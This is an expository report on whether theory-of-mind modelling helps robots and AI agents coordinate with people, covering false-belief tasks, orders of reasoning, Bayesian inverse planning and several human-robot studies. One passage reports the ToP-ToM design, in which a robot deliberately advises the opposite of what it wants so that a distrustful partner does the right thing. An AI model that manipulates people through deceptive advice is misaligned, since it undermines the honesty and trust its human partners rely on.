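# Does theory-of-mind modelling help AI agents and robots coordinate with people?

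## What theory of mind means for people and for robots

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use them to predict and respond to what they do. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then mostly in young children. Roboticists and AI researchers have since tried to build something like it into machines that work alongside people. Suppose a woman making tea reaches for a jar that she thinks holds sugar, but her robot helper saw someone refill it with salt while she was out of the room. Researchers hope that a robot could use theory of mind to recognise her mistaken belief and respond to it.

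Suppose the robot tracks only the physical state of the kitchen. The jar holds salt and she is reaching for it, so the robot infers that she wants salt and might slide the jar towards her. To do better, it has to represent her belief that the jar holds sugar and her desire for sweet tea. No camera picks these up directly, so the robot has to infer them from what she has seen and what she does, for instance by Bayesian reasoning. Her belief about the jar is a false belief, meaning one that is no longer true or never was. False beliefs get so much attention in this field because they separate what a person believes from what is true, and the two usually match. When she is right about the jar, a robot can predict her actions from the jar alone, and an observer couldn't tell whether it had modelled her mind.

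### Orders of theory of mind

Psychologists test for this ability in children with the Sally-Anne task, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 1985. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket. At two and a half, more than four in five children get this kind of question wrong; at three years and eight months about half get it right, and a year later about three quarters do. The young ones are not guessing, either. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, note that most three-year-olds name the place where the object really is. (Some experiments credit infants with an earlier grasp of false belief, but *Longitudinal Relations Among Theory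 of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind* points to failed replications.)

The ice-cream van task, which Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer published in 1985, tests whether children can work out what one person believes about another person's belief. John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park. Later, each hears separately that the van has moved to the church, and neither knows that the other has heard. The child must then say where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The correct answer is the park, because John doesn't know that Mary has heard about the move. A child who answers "the church" may understand where Mary believes the van is but has missed what John believes about her belief.

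Estimates of when children manage this vary a lot. *Desires and beliefs* (Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that puts the age at about seven for the original story and about five for a simplified one with fewer characters and scenes. But in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* (Fadda, Parisi and colleagues, 2016), only half of 30 typically developing boys, with an average age of ten and a half, passed a written version. One story given to 30 boys is weak evidence for so late an age, but the spread of estimates suggests that the task depends on memory and language as well as theory of mind.

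Arslan and colleagues used a story to test which level of reasoning children apply. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and goes out. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her do it through the window, but she does not notice him. Later, while both are away, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. Participants were asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look for it. Answering "the TV stand" takes only zero-order reasoning, which uses facts about the world without considering anyone's mind. "The toy box" is where Murat believes the chocolate is, so that answer takes first-order theory of mind, a representation of what one person believes or wants. The correct answer, "the drawer", takes second-order theory of mind, here a representation of what Ayla believes about Murat's belief. Of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65%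 were first-order and 29% were zero-order.

The kitchen robot works at zero order when it represents the salt in the jar, and at first order when it represents the woman's belief that the jar holds sugar. It works at second order if it also represents what she believes about its own beliefs. She doesn't know that the robot saw the swap, so if its arm suddenly blocks her hand, the movement will look to her like a fault. The robot should therefore explain why it moved.

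Papers count these orders differently. The count above, which this report uses from here on, is the one Verbrugge (2013) sets out in *Logic in the Lab*. Zero order concerns facts about the world, and each further order models reasoning one order below. "Higher-order" means second order and above. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, count the subject's own mental state as first order, so their second order is first order here. They report that OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which they tested in January 2024, scored higher than adults at sixth order, which is fifth order on Verbrugge's count. The difference, 92.9% against 82.1%, was not statistically significant.

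*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) instead measures how deeply an agent reasons about its partner's next action. Its zero-order agent treats the partner as part of the environment, and its first-order agent predicts the partner's move. Neither agent needs to represent the partner's beliefs. Such a predictor is a partner model, meaning anything an agent uses to predict its partner, whether or not it represents beliefs and goals.

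Counting the "thinks" in a question can also overstate how much reasoning the answer takes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together and knew that the others were watching, the answer is where the cake is. The top level of Hi-ToM, a test for language models, has 120 nominally fourth-order questions, but only three of them need a separate event for each layer of belief. The paper introduces questions that do need every layer. GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, answered 92% of them correctly at first order, 62% at second and 32.5% at fourth when it had to answer directly. People got about 9% right at fourth and fifth order combined, though unlike the models they had to answer from memory.

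### Joint action

Helping someone make tea is a small case of joint action, in which two or more agents coordinate their actions in space and time to bring about a shared result. Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Action*, use the example of two people carrying a sofa. They have to decide who walks backwards, and they have to lift at the same moment. If they reach a closed door, whoever is nearer opens it while the other takes more of the weight. If a dog is in the way, it matters whether both of them have seen it and whether each can tell that the other has.

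Much of this coordination takes no reasoning about beliefs. People who have to press keys in time with a partner make their own presses more regular, which makes them easier to predict. In another experiment that Vesper and colleagues describe, pairs who could neither see nor hear each other had to jump different distances and land together. Knowing how far their partner had to jump was enough for them to do it. Results like these support the view that people can often act together without mind-reading.

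Theory of mind is more clearly useful when partners know different things. *Toward Self-Aware Robots* (Chatila, Renaudo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a PR2, a two-armed research robot, cleaning a table with a person. Their shared plan is to remove three books, sweep the table, and put the books back. Each of them can reach a book that the other can't. The person steps out and misses the sweeping, then comes back and stands idle because she thinks the table is still dirty. A robot that tracks only the table can't tell why she has stopped. If it also tracks what she believes about the task, it can work out the reason and tell her that the sweeping is done. It can also keep quiet when she has seen the sweeping for herself.

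### Passing a test, seeming to understand, helping the team

Researchers make three claims about robots with theory of mind: that the robot passes a false-belief test, that it seems to understand people, and that a team with such a robot does better. Any of these claims can be true without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

Robots passed the Sally-Anne task some time ago. Chatila and colleagues cite two groups whose robots did so by representing other agents' mental states. Language models also pass, at least sometimes, although Gurney, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems*, recall Ullman's 2023 finding that trivial changes to a task could make them fail. Even reliable success on these tests would not show that a robot can use the ability in the kitchen, where nobody asks it where the woman thinks the sugar is. Gurney and colleagues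 see this as a general weakness of current systems, which infer mental states only when explicitly instructed to. A robot that does infer what the woman believes still has to decide what to do about it, in time to intervene. *ToP-ToM* (2023) points out that earlier research on false belief examined whether robots could pass the tests but neglected how such reasoning should enter into their decisions.

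Seeming to understand people is easier than modelling what they believe. ELIZA, the conversational program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, followed a script and did not represent anyone's beliefs, yet Gurney and colleagues recount that people who talked to it hinted that it understood their psychological needs. Conversely, a robot that quietly puts the real sugar within the woman's reach has modelled her correctly, but she may never notice that it did anything.

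The claim that theory of mind helps a team is the one with practical consequences, but papers often assume it rather than test it. *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics* (2019) notes that false-belief tasks are the standard measure of theory of mind in humans, and infers that robots able to solve them may be a great step towards more fluid interaction. That may be true, but solving the task does not test whether a robot works better with people. Tavella and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a computational model for higher orders of Theory of Mind*, argue for second-order theory of mind by pointing to warehouses and the care of elderly people. Their proposed experiment would check whether a model can predict what one simulated agent believes about another's belief. This is a harder version of the Sally-Anne task, and a good score on it would not show whether second-order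 theory of mind helps robots work with people in warehouses.

### How to test whether the team does better

The most direct test is an on/off comparison, which runs the same agent with and without its theory-of-mind component. How much this shows depends on what the agent does without the component. Suppose the kitchen robot warns the woman about the salt when the component is on and says nothing when it is off. If she ruins fewer cups of tea with the component on, the warnings help. But a robot that announced every change it saw would also save the tea, without tracking what she believes. To show that belief tracking itself helps, the experimenter also has to test that robot, preferably in a kitchen busy enough for constant announcements to become a nuisance.

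Many comparisons test theory of mind only as part of a larger model. Gurney and colleagues summarise an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which people and AI agents cooperated to avoid traps in a simulated navigation task. One agent used a model based on decision theory and theory of mind to choose what to tell its partner. People performed better with this agent than with one that followed a heuristic, and they rated it more highly. The comparison does not show how much theory of mind contributed to these results.

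Experimenters also have to decide whether each participant works with both versions or only one. In a within-subject design, every participant works with both, so a clumsy cook affects the results for both equally, and the study can detect a modest difference with a fairly small group. The drawback is carry-over from one version to the next. Someone who has once tasted salt in her tea will check the jar next time, whatever the robot does. Varying the order across participants balances this effect but doesn't remove it. In a between-subject design, each participant works with only one version, so nothing carries over, but differences in skill between participants add noise, and the study needs many more people.

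Sometimes the theory of mind in an experiment belongs to a person. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden operator supplies part of the robot's apparent ability, for instance by watching through a camera and triggering the warning at the right moment. This is a reasonable way to test how people react to a robot that gets their beliefs right, but it cannot show that a robot would do so without the operator.

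Other experiments replace the human with a simulated partner, a program used to train or test an agent. *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) includes a false-belief test with such a partner. A drill lies in one of two boxes, and the robot may or may not switch the boxes while the simulated human isn't watching. The robot then has to predict where the simulated human believes the drill is. That belief is a probability for left and right, and the researchers' rule is that it stays the same when the simulated human walks away. In most cases the LEAPT method predicted such beliefs more accurately than the alternatives. Real people probably follow the rule most of the time, but they also forget, or half suspect that someone has moved the boxes, and success with the program is no evidence that the robot could handle these cases.

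Whatever the design, the results fall into three kinds. The first is the team's task performance, in measures such as score, time, errors or completed orders. The second is how the partners share the work, including who gets the tedious part and how long each one waits. The third is how people feel about the agent, which researchers usually learn from questionnaires about trust, liking or perceived intelligence.

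Team performance and trust can move in opposite directions. *ToP-ToM* considers a robot whose human partner wrongly believes that it performs badly. The best policy for team performance is then reverse psychology. The robot advises the opposite of what it wants done and relies on the person to reject the advice. This improves the team's score, but presumably only until the person catches on. The model therefore adjusts the robot's reward during the interaction to balance maintaining trust against team performance.

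Papers often report Cohen's d, which makes it possible to compare effects measured in different units, such as seconds and questionnaire points. It is the difference between the averages of two conditions divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores typically vary. A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

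## The case for robots that infer beliefs and goals

People act on what they believe, so a robot that tracks only the state of the world will mispredict them whenever their beliefs are wrong. This is the main argument for giving robots first-order theory of mind, and the salt jar illustrates it. *Coordination in Human-Robot Teams Using Mental Modeling and Plan Recognition* (Talamadupula, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how such a mistake could disrupt a team. Rooms 1 and 2 are at one end of a long hallway, and rooms 3, 4 and 5 are at the other. A rescue commander in room 3 is about to treat casualties in room 5 and knows of only one medical kit, in room 2. A colleague has just put a second kit in room 4 and has told only the robot. The colleague then asks the robot to bring a kit to room 1.

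A robot that reasons from the facts will expect the commander to take the kit in room 4, so it will go for the one in room 2. But the commander hasn't heard about the new kit and will walk the length of the hallway to room 2 as well. A robot that represents the commander's belief can foresee this and take the kit in room 4 instead. (It could also tell the commander about the new kit, which would save a long walk.)

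The system makes this prediction with an ordinary planning program. The robot stores statements about the world separately from statements about what the commander believes. It gives the planner the commander's beliefs as if they were facts, adds the commander's goal, and uses the resulting plan as its prediction. Talamadupula and colleagues ran the system on a PR2 as a proof of concept, using typed text instead of speech recognition. The robot learns about the commander's beliefs and goals mostly from conversation. When nobody mentions them, it has to infer them from what the commander does.

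### From actions back to beliefs

Actions rarely point to a single belief. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) describe Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, perhaps he knew the library was closed and came to use the night drop box. Each explanation pairs a belief with a desire, so an observer can't infer one without considering the other.

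Bayesian theory of mind infers a person's beliefs and goals by inverse planning. It starts with a model of which actions would be sensible given particular beliefs and goals, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's beliefs and goals from her observed actions.

The forward model treats the person as if she were solving a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical model of choosing actions when the true state is uncertain. In the kitchen, let the sugar be in either the left or the right cupboard. The woman's belief is a pair of probabilities, one for each cupboard. Her goal is a set of rewards, such as a large one for finding sugar, and every step she takes has a small cost. When she sees something new, she updates her belief:

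new belief in a state ∝ P(what she sees | that state) × old belief in that state

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If she opens the left cupboard and finds no sugar, her probability for "left" drops almost to zero. It needn't reach zero, because the 2011 model allows for a small chance that people overlook what is in front of them.

She then chooses what to do. The model gives each action a value, Q, which is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and continues sensibly, minus the costs. Real people don't always pick the best action, so the model makes her noisily rational:

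P(action | belief, goal) ∝ exp(βQ)

The number β sets how reliably she picks the better option. If going left is worth one unit more to her than going right, she chooses at random when β is 0, goes left 73% of the time when β is 1, and goes left 92% of the time when β is 2.5. Without this allowance for error, the robot could permanently rule out the true explanation after a single odd step.

The robot can see her actions but not her belief or her goal. Bayes' rule lets it reason from one to the other:

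P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability the robot assigns to each combination of belief and goal before she moves. The term before it comes from the forward model and raises the probability of combinations that would make her actions likely.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot has no information about whether the woman thinks the sugar is on the left or the right, so it gives "left" a prior of 0.5. It assumes she wants sugar. She would walk left with probability 0.9 if she thinks the sugar is there, and with probability 0.2 if she thinks it is on the right. She walks left. The weight for "left" is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and for "right" it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Dividing 0.45 by the total of 0.55 gives a posterior, or updated probability, of 0.82 that she thinks the sugar is on the left.

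Next she opens the left cupboard. If she would do this with probability 0.8 when she expects sugar there and 0.1 when she doesn't, the weights become 0.36 and 0.01, and the posterior rises to 0.97. If she had instead turned round halfway, with probability 0.1 under "left" and 0.6 under "right", the weights would have become 0.045 and 0.06, and the posterior would have fallen to 0.43.

The robot's task is harder when it is also unsure of her goal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she wants coffee, which she knows is on the left. After her first step, the robot has to compare four combinations of goal and belief.

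| Where she thinks the sugar is | What she wants | Prior | Chance of walking left | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Sugar | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.581 |
| Right | Sugar | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.129 |
| Left | Coffee | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.145 |
| Right | Coffee | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.145 |

The probability that she thinks the sugar is on the left is now 0.73 instead of 0.82, because wanting coffee would explain the same step. The probability that she wants coffee has risen from 0.20 to 0.29. A robot that assumed she wanted sugar would be too confident about her belief, and if the sugar is really on the right, it might interrupt her to correct a mistake she hasn't made.

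A robot will often have a better prior than 0.5. If it saw her put the sugar on the left, and someone moved the sugar while she was out, the robot can start out nearly certain that she still thinks it is on the left. An observer can infer a belief forwards from what a person has seen, backwards from what she does, or both ways at once, as Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Many robot systems use only the forward route, which takes much less computation.

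Inferring beliefs and goals by working backward takes a lot of computation because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every combination it considers, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten objects that could each be in any of five places have almost ten million possible arrangements. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps this manageable by splitting a belief into separate probabilities for each object's location, which takes only 50 numbers here. But a belief split this way can't represent links between objects, such as the cup being wherever the saucer is.

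Someone also has to decide which beliefs and goals the model should include. In the kitchen example, a robot whose designer forgot about coffee could not infer that she wants any. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this step by proposing a model for the situation, running the inference, and adjusting the model as needed. Its examples are questions from theory-of-mind benchmarks rather than observations of people at work.

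### Do the inferences match people's?

In 2017, Baker and colleagues tested a Bayesian theory-of-mind model on animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, the student sees a Korean food truck, walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although there was none. The model's inferences matched theirs. The student would have stopped at the first truck if he had wanted Korean food most, or stayed at the second if he had wanted Lebanese.

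Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his initial belief in 73 such scenarios. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers also tested a version that assumes the student always knows where the trucks are. Its correlation with people's belief ratings was about zero, as expected for a model that can't represent a false belief. More importantly, its correlation for desires was only 0.72, so leaving out beliefs also worsened the inferences about what the student wanted.

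A much simpler model used no planning or beliefs, only cues such as whether the student was moving towards a truck. It matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, at 0.77, but reached only 0.62 on desires. Its ten weights were fitted to the participants' own ratings, yet its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation inside each. Still, its score on beliefs challenges the view that only a planning model can track them.

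The full model's advantage was clearer in the second experiment. People couldn't see where three food carts were and had to work it out from the student's search. He might look at one cart, walk on to another, and then turn back to the first. The full model correlated with people's answers at 0.91, against 0.61 for the movement cues and 0.63 for the version without false beliefs. A robot with this ability could learn about parts of a room it can't see by watching someone who can.

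These experiments compare the model's inferences with those of human observers, not with actual mental states, because the triangle being observed has none. According to *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), researchers usually evaluate such models this way. Good agreement suggests that people reason about others roughly as the model does, but it doesn't show that the model can predict what a real cook will do next. The first analysis also left out five scenarios because no rational student would have taken those paths, whereas a kitchen robot has to deal with people even when they behave oddly.

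### Explaining an unexpected action

Other robots reason about beliefs without full inverse planning. *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind* (Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, 2011) focuses on unexpected actions by a human teammate. The robot runs simulations with several hypothetical cognitive models of the teammate, each representing something different she might be thinking, and looks for the most likely cause of her action.

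The robot considers that a person may act unexpectedly either because her knowledge or beliefs differ from its own, or because she shares its knowledge but takes a different path. If she goes to the left cupboard when the sugar is on the right, she may be mistaken about where the sugar is, or she may be fetching the milk first. The robot needs to correct her only if she is mistaken.

This approach resembles simulation theory, the view in psychology and philosophy that people understand others by simulating their perception and thinking. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* contrasts it with "theory theory", the view that people apply general rules about how minds work, and notes that recent accounts tend to combine the two. Robots can also combine them by using a Bayesian model, which contains general rules about rational choice but has to simulate a planner to apply them.

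Hiatt and colleagues evaluated the robot by how people saw it. Participants judged it a more natural and more intelligent teammate than two alternatives. When the person did something unexpected, one alternative said nothing and the other only pointed out that the action wasn't what it had expected. Because the second alternative also spoke, the better ratings can't be due to talking alone. They may still be due to the robot offering an explanation, whether or not the explanation was right.

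### Speaking only when a gap matters

A robot that knows what its partner believes can also decide what isn't worth saying. *An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution* (Devin and Alami, 2016) describes a robot built to track what a person knows about their shared plan. *Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action* (Devin, 2017) explains the method in detail. The robot estimates the person's goal, the goal she thinks the robot has, her view of the world, and which steps she thinks are done, under way, ready to start or still to come. Devin describes this as first-order theory of mind. Estimating what the person thinks the robot's goal is would strictly count as second order, but the robot assumes that anyone who can see it knows its goal.

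The robot uses fixed rules to update its estimate of what the person knows. If she can see whoever is carrying out a step, the robot assumes she knows about it. She can also infer a step from its visible effects, as when she comes back and finds a book on the shelf. If a step has no visible effect, such as filling an opaque bottle, she learns of it only by doing it herself, watching it or hearing about it.

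The robot compares this estimate with its own record and speaks when a difference could affect the task. Before the person's turn, it checks whether she knows that she can act, and tells her about any finished step or condition she has missed. If she wrongly thinks it is her turn, it corrects her. It announces its own actions when she doesn't expect them. If she should know what to do but does nothing, the robot first assumes that its estimate is probably wrong and asks her to act. If that fails, it looks for a plan that doesn't require her to act.

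Devin first tested this with a simulated partner who left at a random moment and later came back. The tasks were the table-cleaning job with the books and one in which the partner and a PR2 scanned coloured objects and sorted them into boxes. Across 100 runs, the belief-tracking robot gave an average of 0.94 pieces of information per run in the cleaning task and 0.41 in the sorting task. A robot that reported every action the partner had missed gave 2.14 and 2.61, and one that reported everything it did gave 3.72 and 10.

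The comparison with the middle robot is fairly demanding because that robot also had to keep track of what the partner had missed. The remaining reduction in speech came from working out what the partner could infer alone and what she didn't need to know. But the simulation counted only how much the robot said, and saying less is an improvement only if real people already know what the robot leaves out.

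### Devin's study with 21 people

Devin then tested the full system on a real PR2 with 21 people, who again scanned and sorted coloured cubes with it. Participants kept their cubes and some of their boxes in another room, so that they would miss some of the robot's actions while they were away. In trial sessions, some people tried not to miss any by staying in front of the robot whenever it had a cube to scan and hurrying through their errands, so Devin had the experimenter call participants away to build something out of Lego. In a small space, attentive partners may leave the robot few false beliefs to correct, which limits the practical case for tracking beliefs.

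Each participant worked with four versions of the robot, in random order. Two used an older system that didn't estimate what the person knew. One of these spoke only when strictly necessary, and the other announced everything. The two new versions tracked the person's beliefs, but they also left some decisions about who would do what until the last moment. When either partner could store a red cube, for example, one version asked the person whether she wanted to do it, and the other waited to see whether she would.

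Participants rated the new system significantly higher overall and on five of the six parts of the questionnaire. The exception was the part about what the robot said (p = 0.31), where belief tracking should have helped most. The difference was particularly clear for the robot's choice of actions, probably more because of the flexible division of work than belief tracking. The study always switched the two features on together, so it can't show what belief tracking contributed.

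The ratings of speech also varied between versions of the same system. The robot that asked about red cubes scored higher than the nearly silent one and the one that waited, but not significantly higher than the one that announced everything. Some participants found constant talk reassuring because they did not have to interpret the robot's actions, though they expected it to become annoying with repeated use. So first-time users may not want the short messages that count as a success in simulation. The study measured only participants' ratings, not the team's speed or accuracy.

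### When the estimate is wrong

Görür, Rosman and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Integrating Theory of Mind into Adaptive Decision-Making of Social Robots*, object that Devin and Alami's method assumes the person is committed to the shared goal and the robot can determine her beliefs with certainty. They add that most such systems assume people always welcome help. But a person who looks at an object may not want it, or may want it but not trust the robot to pick it up.

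Their own design estimates how likely each of the person's actions is to be in progress, finished, abandoned or in need of help. A POMDP planner then decides whether to offer help, and it loses reward whenever the person disapproves. The estimator identified the right state 94% of the time, but on sequences that the model itself had generated, so the result is only a check of consistency. The researchers left tests with human data for later.

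Alami's group in Toulouse moved the reasoning about beliefs into the planning stage. Devin's robot detects gaps in the person's knowledge during the task, while the planner in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) looks for them before anyone starts. It builds a tree of possible plans, with a branch for each choice the person might make, and works out what she would have seen along each branch.

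One of the paper's examples is cooking pasta. An earlier version of the planner assumed that everyone knows about every action. But if the robot salts the pasta while the person is in another room, she doesn't know and might add salt again. The new planner predicts this false belief and, if it would harm the task, adds just enough communication to correct it. It still assumes that the robot's own beliefs are always true, so it cannot handle cases where the robot is wrong about the salt.

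*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) covers people who leave knowing that the robot may keep working without them. Such a person has several possibilities in mind rather than one definite false belief. In the paper's example, a person and a robot must sort cubes from two tables into two boxes, one for each table's cubes. The person leaves the main table to fetch a cube from the other, and when she returns, a cube is missing from the main table. If the boxes are transparent, she can see where it went. If they are opaque, the robot can tell her or wait for her to ask. It can also hold back another cube until she returns, so that she sees which box it goes into.

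This last option lets the robot share information without speaking, and a robot that tracked only the cubes would have no reason to wait. The planner also extends to second-order knowledge. The evidence for both planners comes from problems in which the person is simulated. This evidence shows that a computer can find such plans, but a real partner might not notice which box the robot used, or might wonder why it was standing still.

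### Learning from examples

All these designs depend on someone specifying how beliefs lead to actions. Rabinowitz and colleagues (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to learn this relationship from examples. ToMnet observes many different software agents moving around small grid worlds. It summarises an agent's general tendencies from past episodes and its current mental state from the episode so far, then uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

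The researchers included a version of the Sally-Anne task, in which objects sometimes changed places out of the agent's sight. The network learned to predict that the agent would head for the old location. It may have formed something like a concept of false belief or learned a cue that works in these grid worlds, and correct predictions alone don't show which. The experiment used only software agents, which can supply as many training examples as needed, whereas examples of people working with robots are slow and expensive to collect.

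### Tracking intentions in a mixed team

*Simulation theory of mind for heterogeneous human-robot teams* (Nicolescu, Blankenburg and colleagues, 2025) extends the simulation approach to a team of two robots and a person. Each robot stores the task as a tree that records which steps must come in order, which can come in any order, and which are alternatives. The robot uses one copy of the tree to control its own actions and a second copy to represent the person's progress.

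A depth camera follows the person's hand. The robot looks for the object that the hand is approaching fastest and most directly, and marks the matching step as active in the person's copy. Before starting a step, the robot checks that copy for a conflict. If the person has already begun the step, the robot leaves it to her. If both start at about the same time, the robot stops and asks whether she wants to continue.

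The researchers tried this with a PR2, a Baxter (another two-armed robot) and one person, who together moved a toy burger, a cup, a teapot and a sugar container to their places on a table. Twice, the person and a robot chose the same object. The person gave up the cup but kept the teapot, and the team finished the task.

This system only partly implements first-order theory of mind. It represents what the person intends to do but not what she believes, and it assumes that every teammate has the same complete and correct knowledge of the task. If she wrongly thought the teapot should go first, the robot could see her reach for it but couldn't represent her mistaken belief. The human trial was a single demonstration with one of the authors as the teammate, and it didn't compare the robot with the modelling on and off.

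## The case for higher-order theory of mind

The robots described so far model what a person believes about the kitchen, the hallway or the shared task. But the person also guesses what the robot knows and what it will do next, and acts on those guesses. The main argument for second-order theory of mind is that a robot can mispredict her if it misses these guesses, even when it is right about everything she believes about the rest of the world.

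In *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) argue from the example of an autonomous car that intends to merge on a highway while the driver next to it expects it to stay in its lane. If the car models only what the driver wants, it may merge into a gap the driver is about to use. If it also models what the driver expects it to do, it can change its behaviour in time to prevent an accident.

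### An example with sugar and milk

Suppose the sugar is usually in the left cupboard. This morning the woman moved it to the right one while she thought the robot was charging in the hall, but the robot saw her through the doorway. Now she wants tea with milk and sugar. The robot is by the cupboards, and she is by the fridge.

A first-order robot knows that the sugar is in the right cupboard and that its human partner knows this too. The robot is nearer to the sugar, so it expects her to get the milk and opens the right cupboard itself. But she thinks the robot will look in the left one, so she comes over to get the sugar, and nobody fetches the milk. Both knew where everything was. The only false belief was hers about what the robot believed, and a first-order robot can't represent her beliefs about its own beliefs.

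Some numbers make the difference clearer. Say she fetches the sugar herself with probability 0.1 if she thinks the robot knows where it is, and with probability 0.9 if she thinks it doesn't. The first-order robot needs some default, and an obvious one is that she knows what it knows, so it predicts 0.1. (Devin's robot relied on a similar default when it assumed that anyone who could see it knew its goal.) The second-order robot noticed that she had her back to the doorway, so it gives only a 0.2 probability to her thinking that it knows:

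P(she fetches the sugar) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

The robot can therefore get the milk. Better still, it can tell her that it saw her move the sugar, so each can take whatever is nearer. But a robot that simply announced which cupboard it was about to open would also avoid the confusion.

### The cost of another level

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, use a formal version of this idea called an interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP. An I-POMDP adds uncertainty about the other agent. Its interactive state pairs the state of the world with a model of that agent:

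interactive state at level 2 = (state of the world, level-1 model of the person)

The level-1 model of the person contains a level-0 model of the robot, and the nesting stops there. The kitchen has only one jar of sugar and two cupboards, and everyone is sure where the jar is. Even so, a first-order robot has to consider two places where the sugar might be and two where the woman might think it is, which makes four combinations. A second-order robot also has to consider the two places where she might think the robot thinks it is, which makes eight.

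POMDPs are already too hard to solve exactly in most realistic settings, and nesting makes them harder. Callaghan and colleagues avoid this problem by using the I-POMDP only to track beliefs and not to plan ahead, which would take the most computation.

### A proposal from 2024

Tavella and colleagues would rather have a neural network learn nested beliefs from examples. Their paper, *Towards a computational model for higher orders of Theory of Mind*, proposes two ways of extending ToMnet to a pair of agents but reports no results. ToMnet is a network that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained to watch a software agent and predict its behaviour.

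The simpler way is to keep one network, feed it both agents' movements and have it make predictions about both. The alternative is to give each agent its own network. One network predicts what agent A will do, and the other combines that prediction with information about agent B to predict B's mental states. This represents the two minds separately but doubles the model's size.

The planned test takes place in a grid world with a green agent and a black agent, each of which has to reach an intermediate goal and then a final goal. The green agent's intermediate goal may be inside or outside the black agent's field of view. The black agent has to place itself between the green agent and the green agent's final goal, which then moves with a fixed probability. The network must predict where the black agent believes that the green agent believes the final goal is. If the black agent couldn't see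 where the green agent was, it may be wrong about what the green agent saw.

Tavella and colleagues imagine warehouse robots that plan around one another's mental states, and an elder-care robot that considers several people's perspectives before giving advice. As described, both jobs seem to need mainly first-order theory of mind. Their suggestion about trust is a better example of a use for higher-order theory of mind. An existing robot estimates how trustworthy a human partner is, and a second-order version could estimate how much another robot trusts that person.

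The group planned to compare the finished model with human participants in the same grid world but does not appear to have published results since, so nobody yet knows whether either design would learn second-order false beliefs.

### Keeping track of who saw what

A robot had passed a second-order false-belief task some years earlier, without any training on such tasks. In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) gave a Pepper humanoid robot a program that uses logic to work out everyone's beliefs. They believed it was the first robot to pass a higher-order task.

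Dynamic epistemic logic represents beliefs as possible worlds connected by arrows. Each world is a full description of where things are, and the program marks one of them as the actual world. An arrow labelled "Anne" leads to a world she considers possible. To find out what Anne believes, the robot follows her arrows from the actual world. To find out what Anne thinks Sally believes, it follows Anne's arrows and then Sally's. It can continue to any depth.

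When someone moves an object, the program makes two copies of all the worlds. In one copy the object has moved, and in the other nothing has happened. For people who saw the move, the arrows stay inside the changed copy. For people who missed it, the arrows lead to the unchanged copy, where the old arrows are still in place. So someone who missed the move also continues to think that everyone else's beliefs are the same as before.

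In the first-order experiment, 50 people unfamiliar with the robot played Sally and Anne in 25 runs, using coloured cubes and lidded boxes. They could move the cubes and leave the room freely. The robot identified their false beliefs correctly every time, but in most runs they had to repeat at least one action that the cameras had missed, usually because a cube moved too fast. None of these problems came from the robot's logic, but a robot in a real kitchen couldn't ask people to repeat their actions more slowly.

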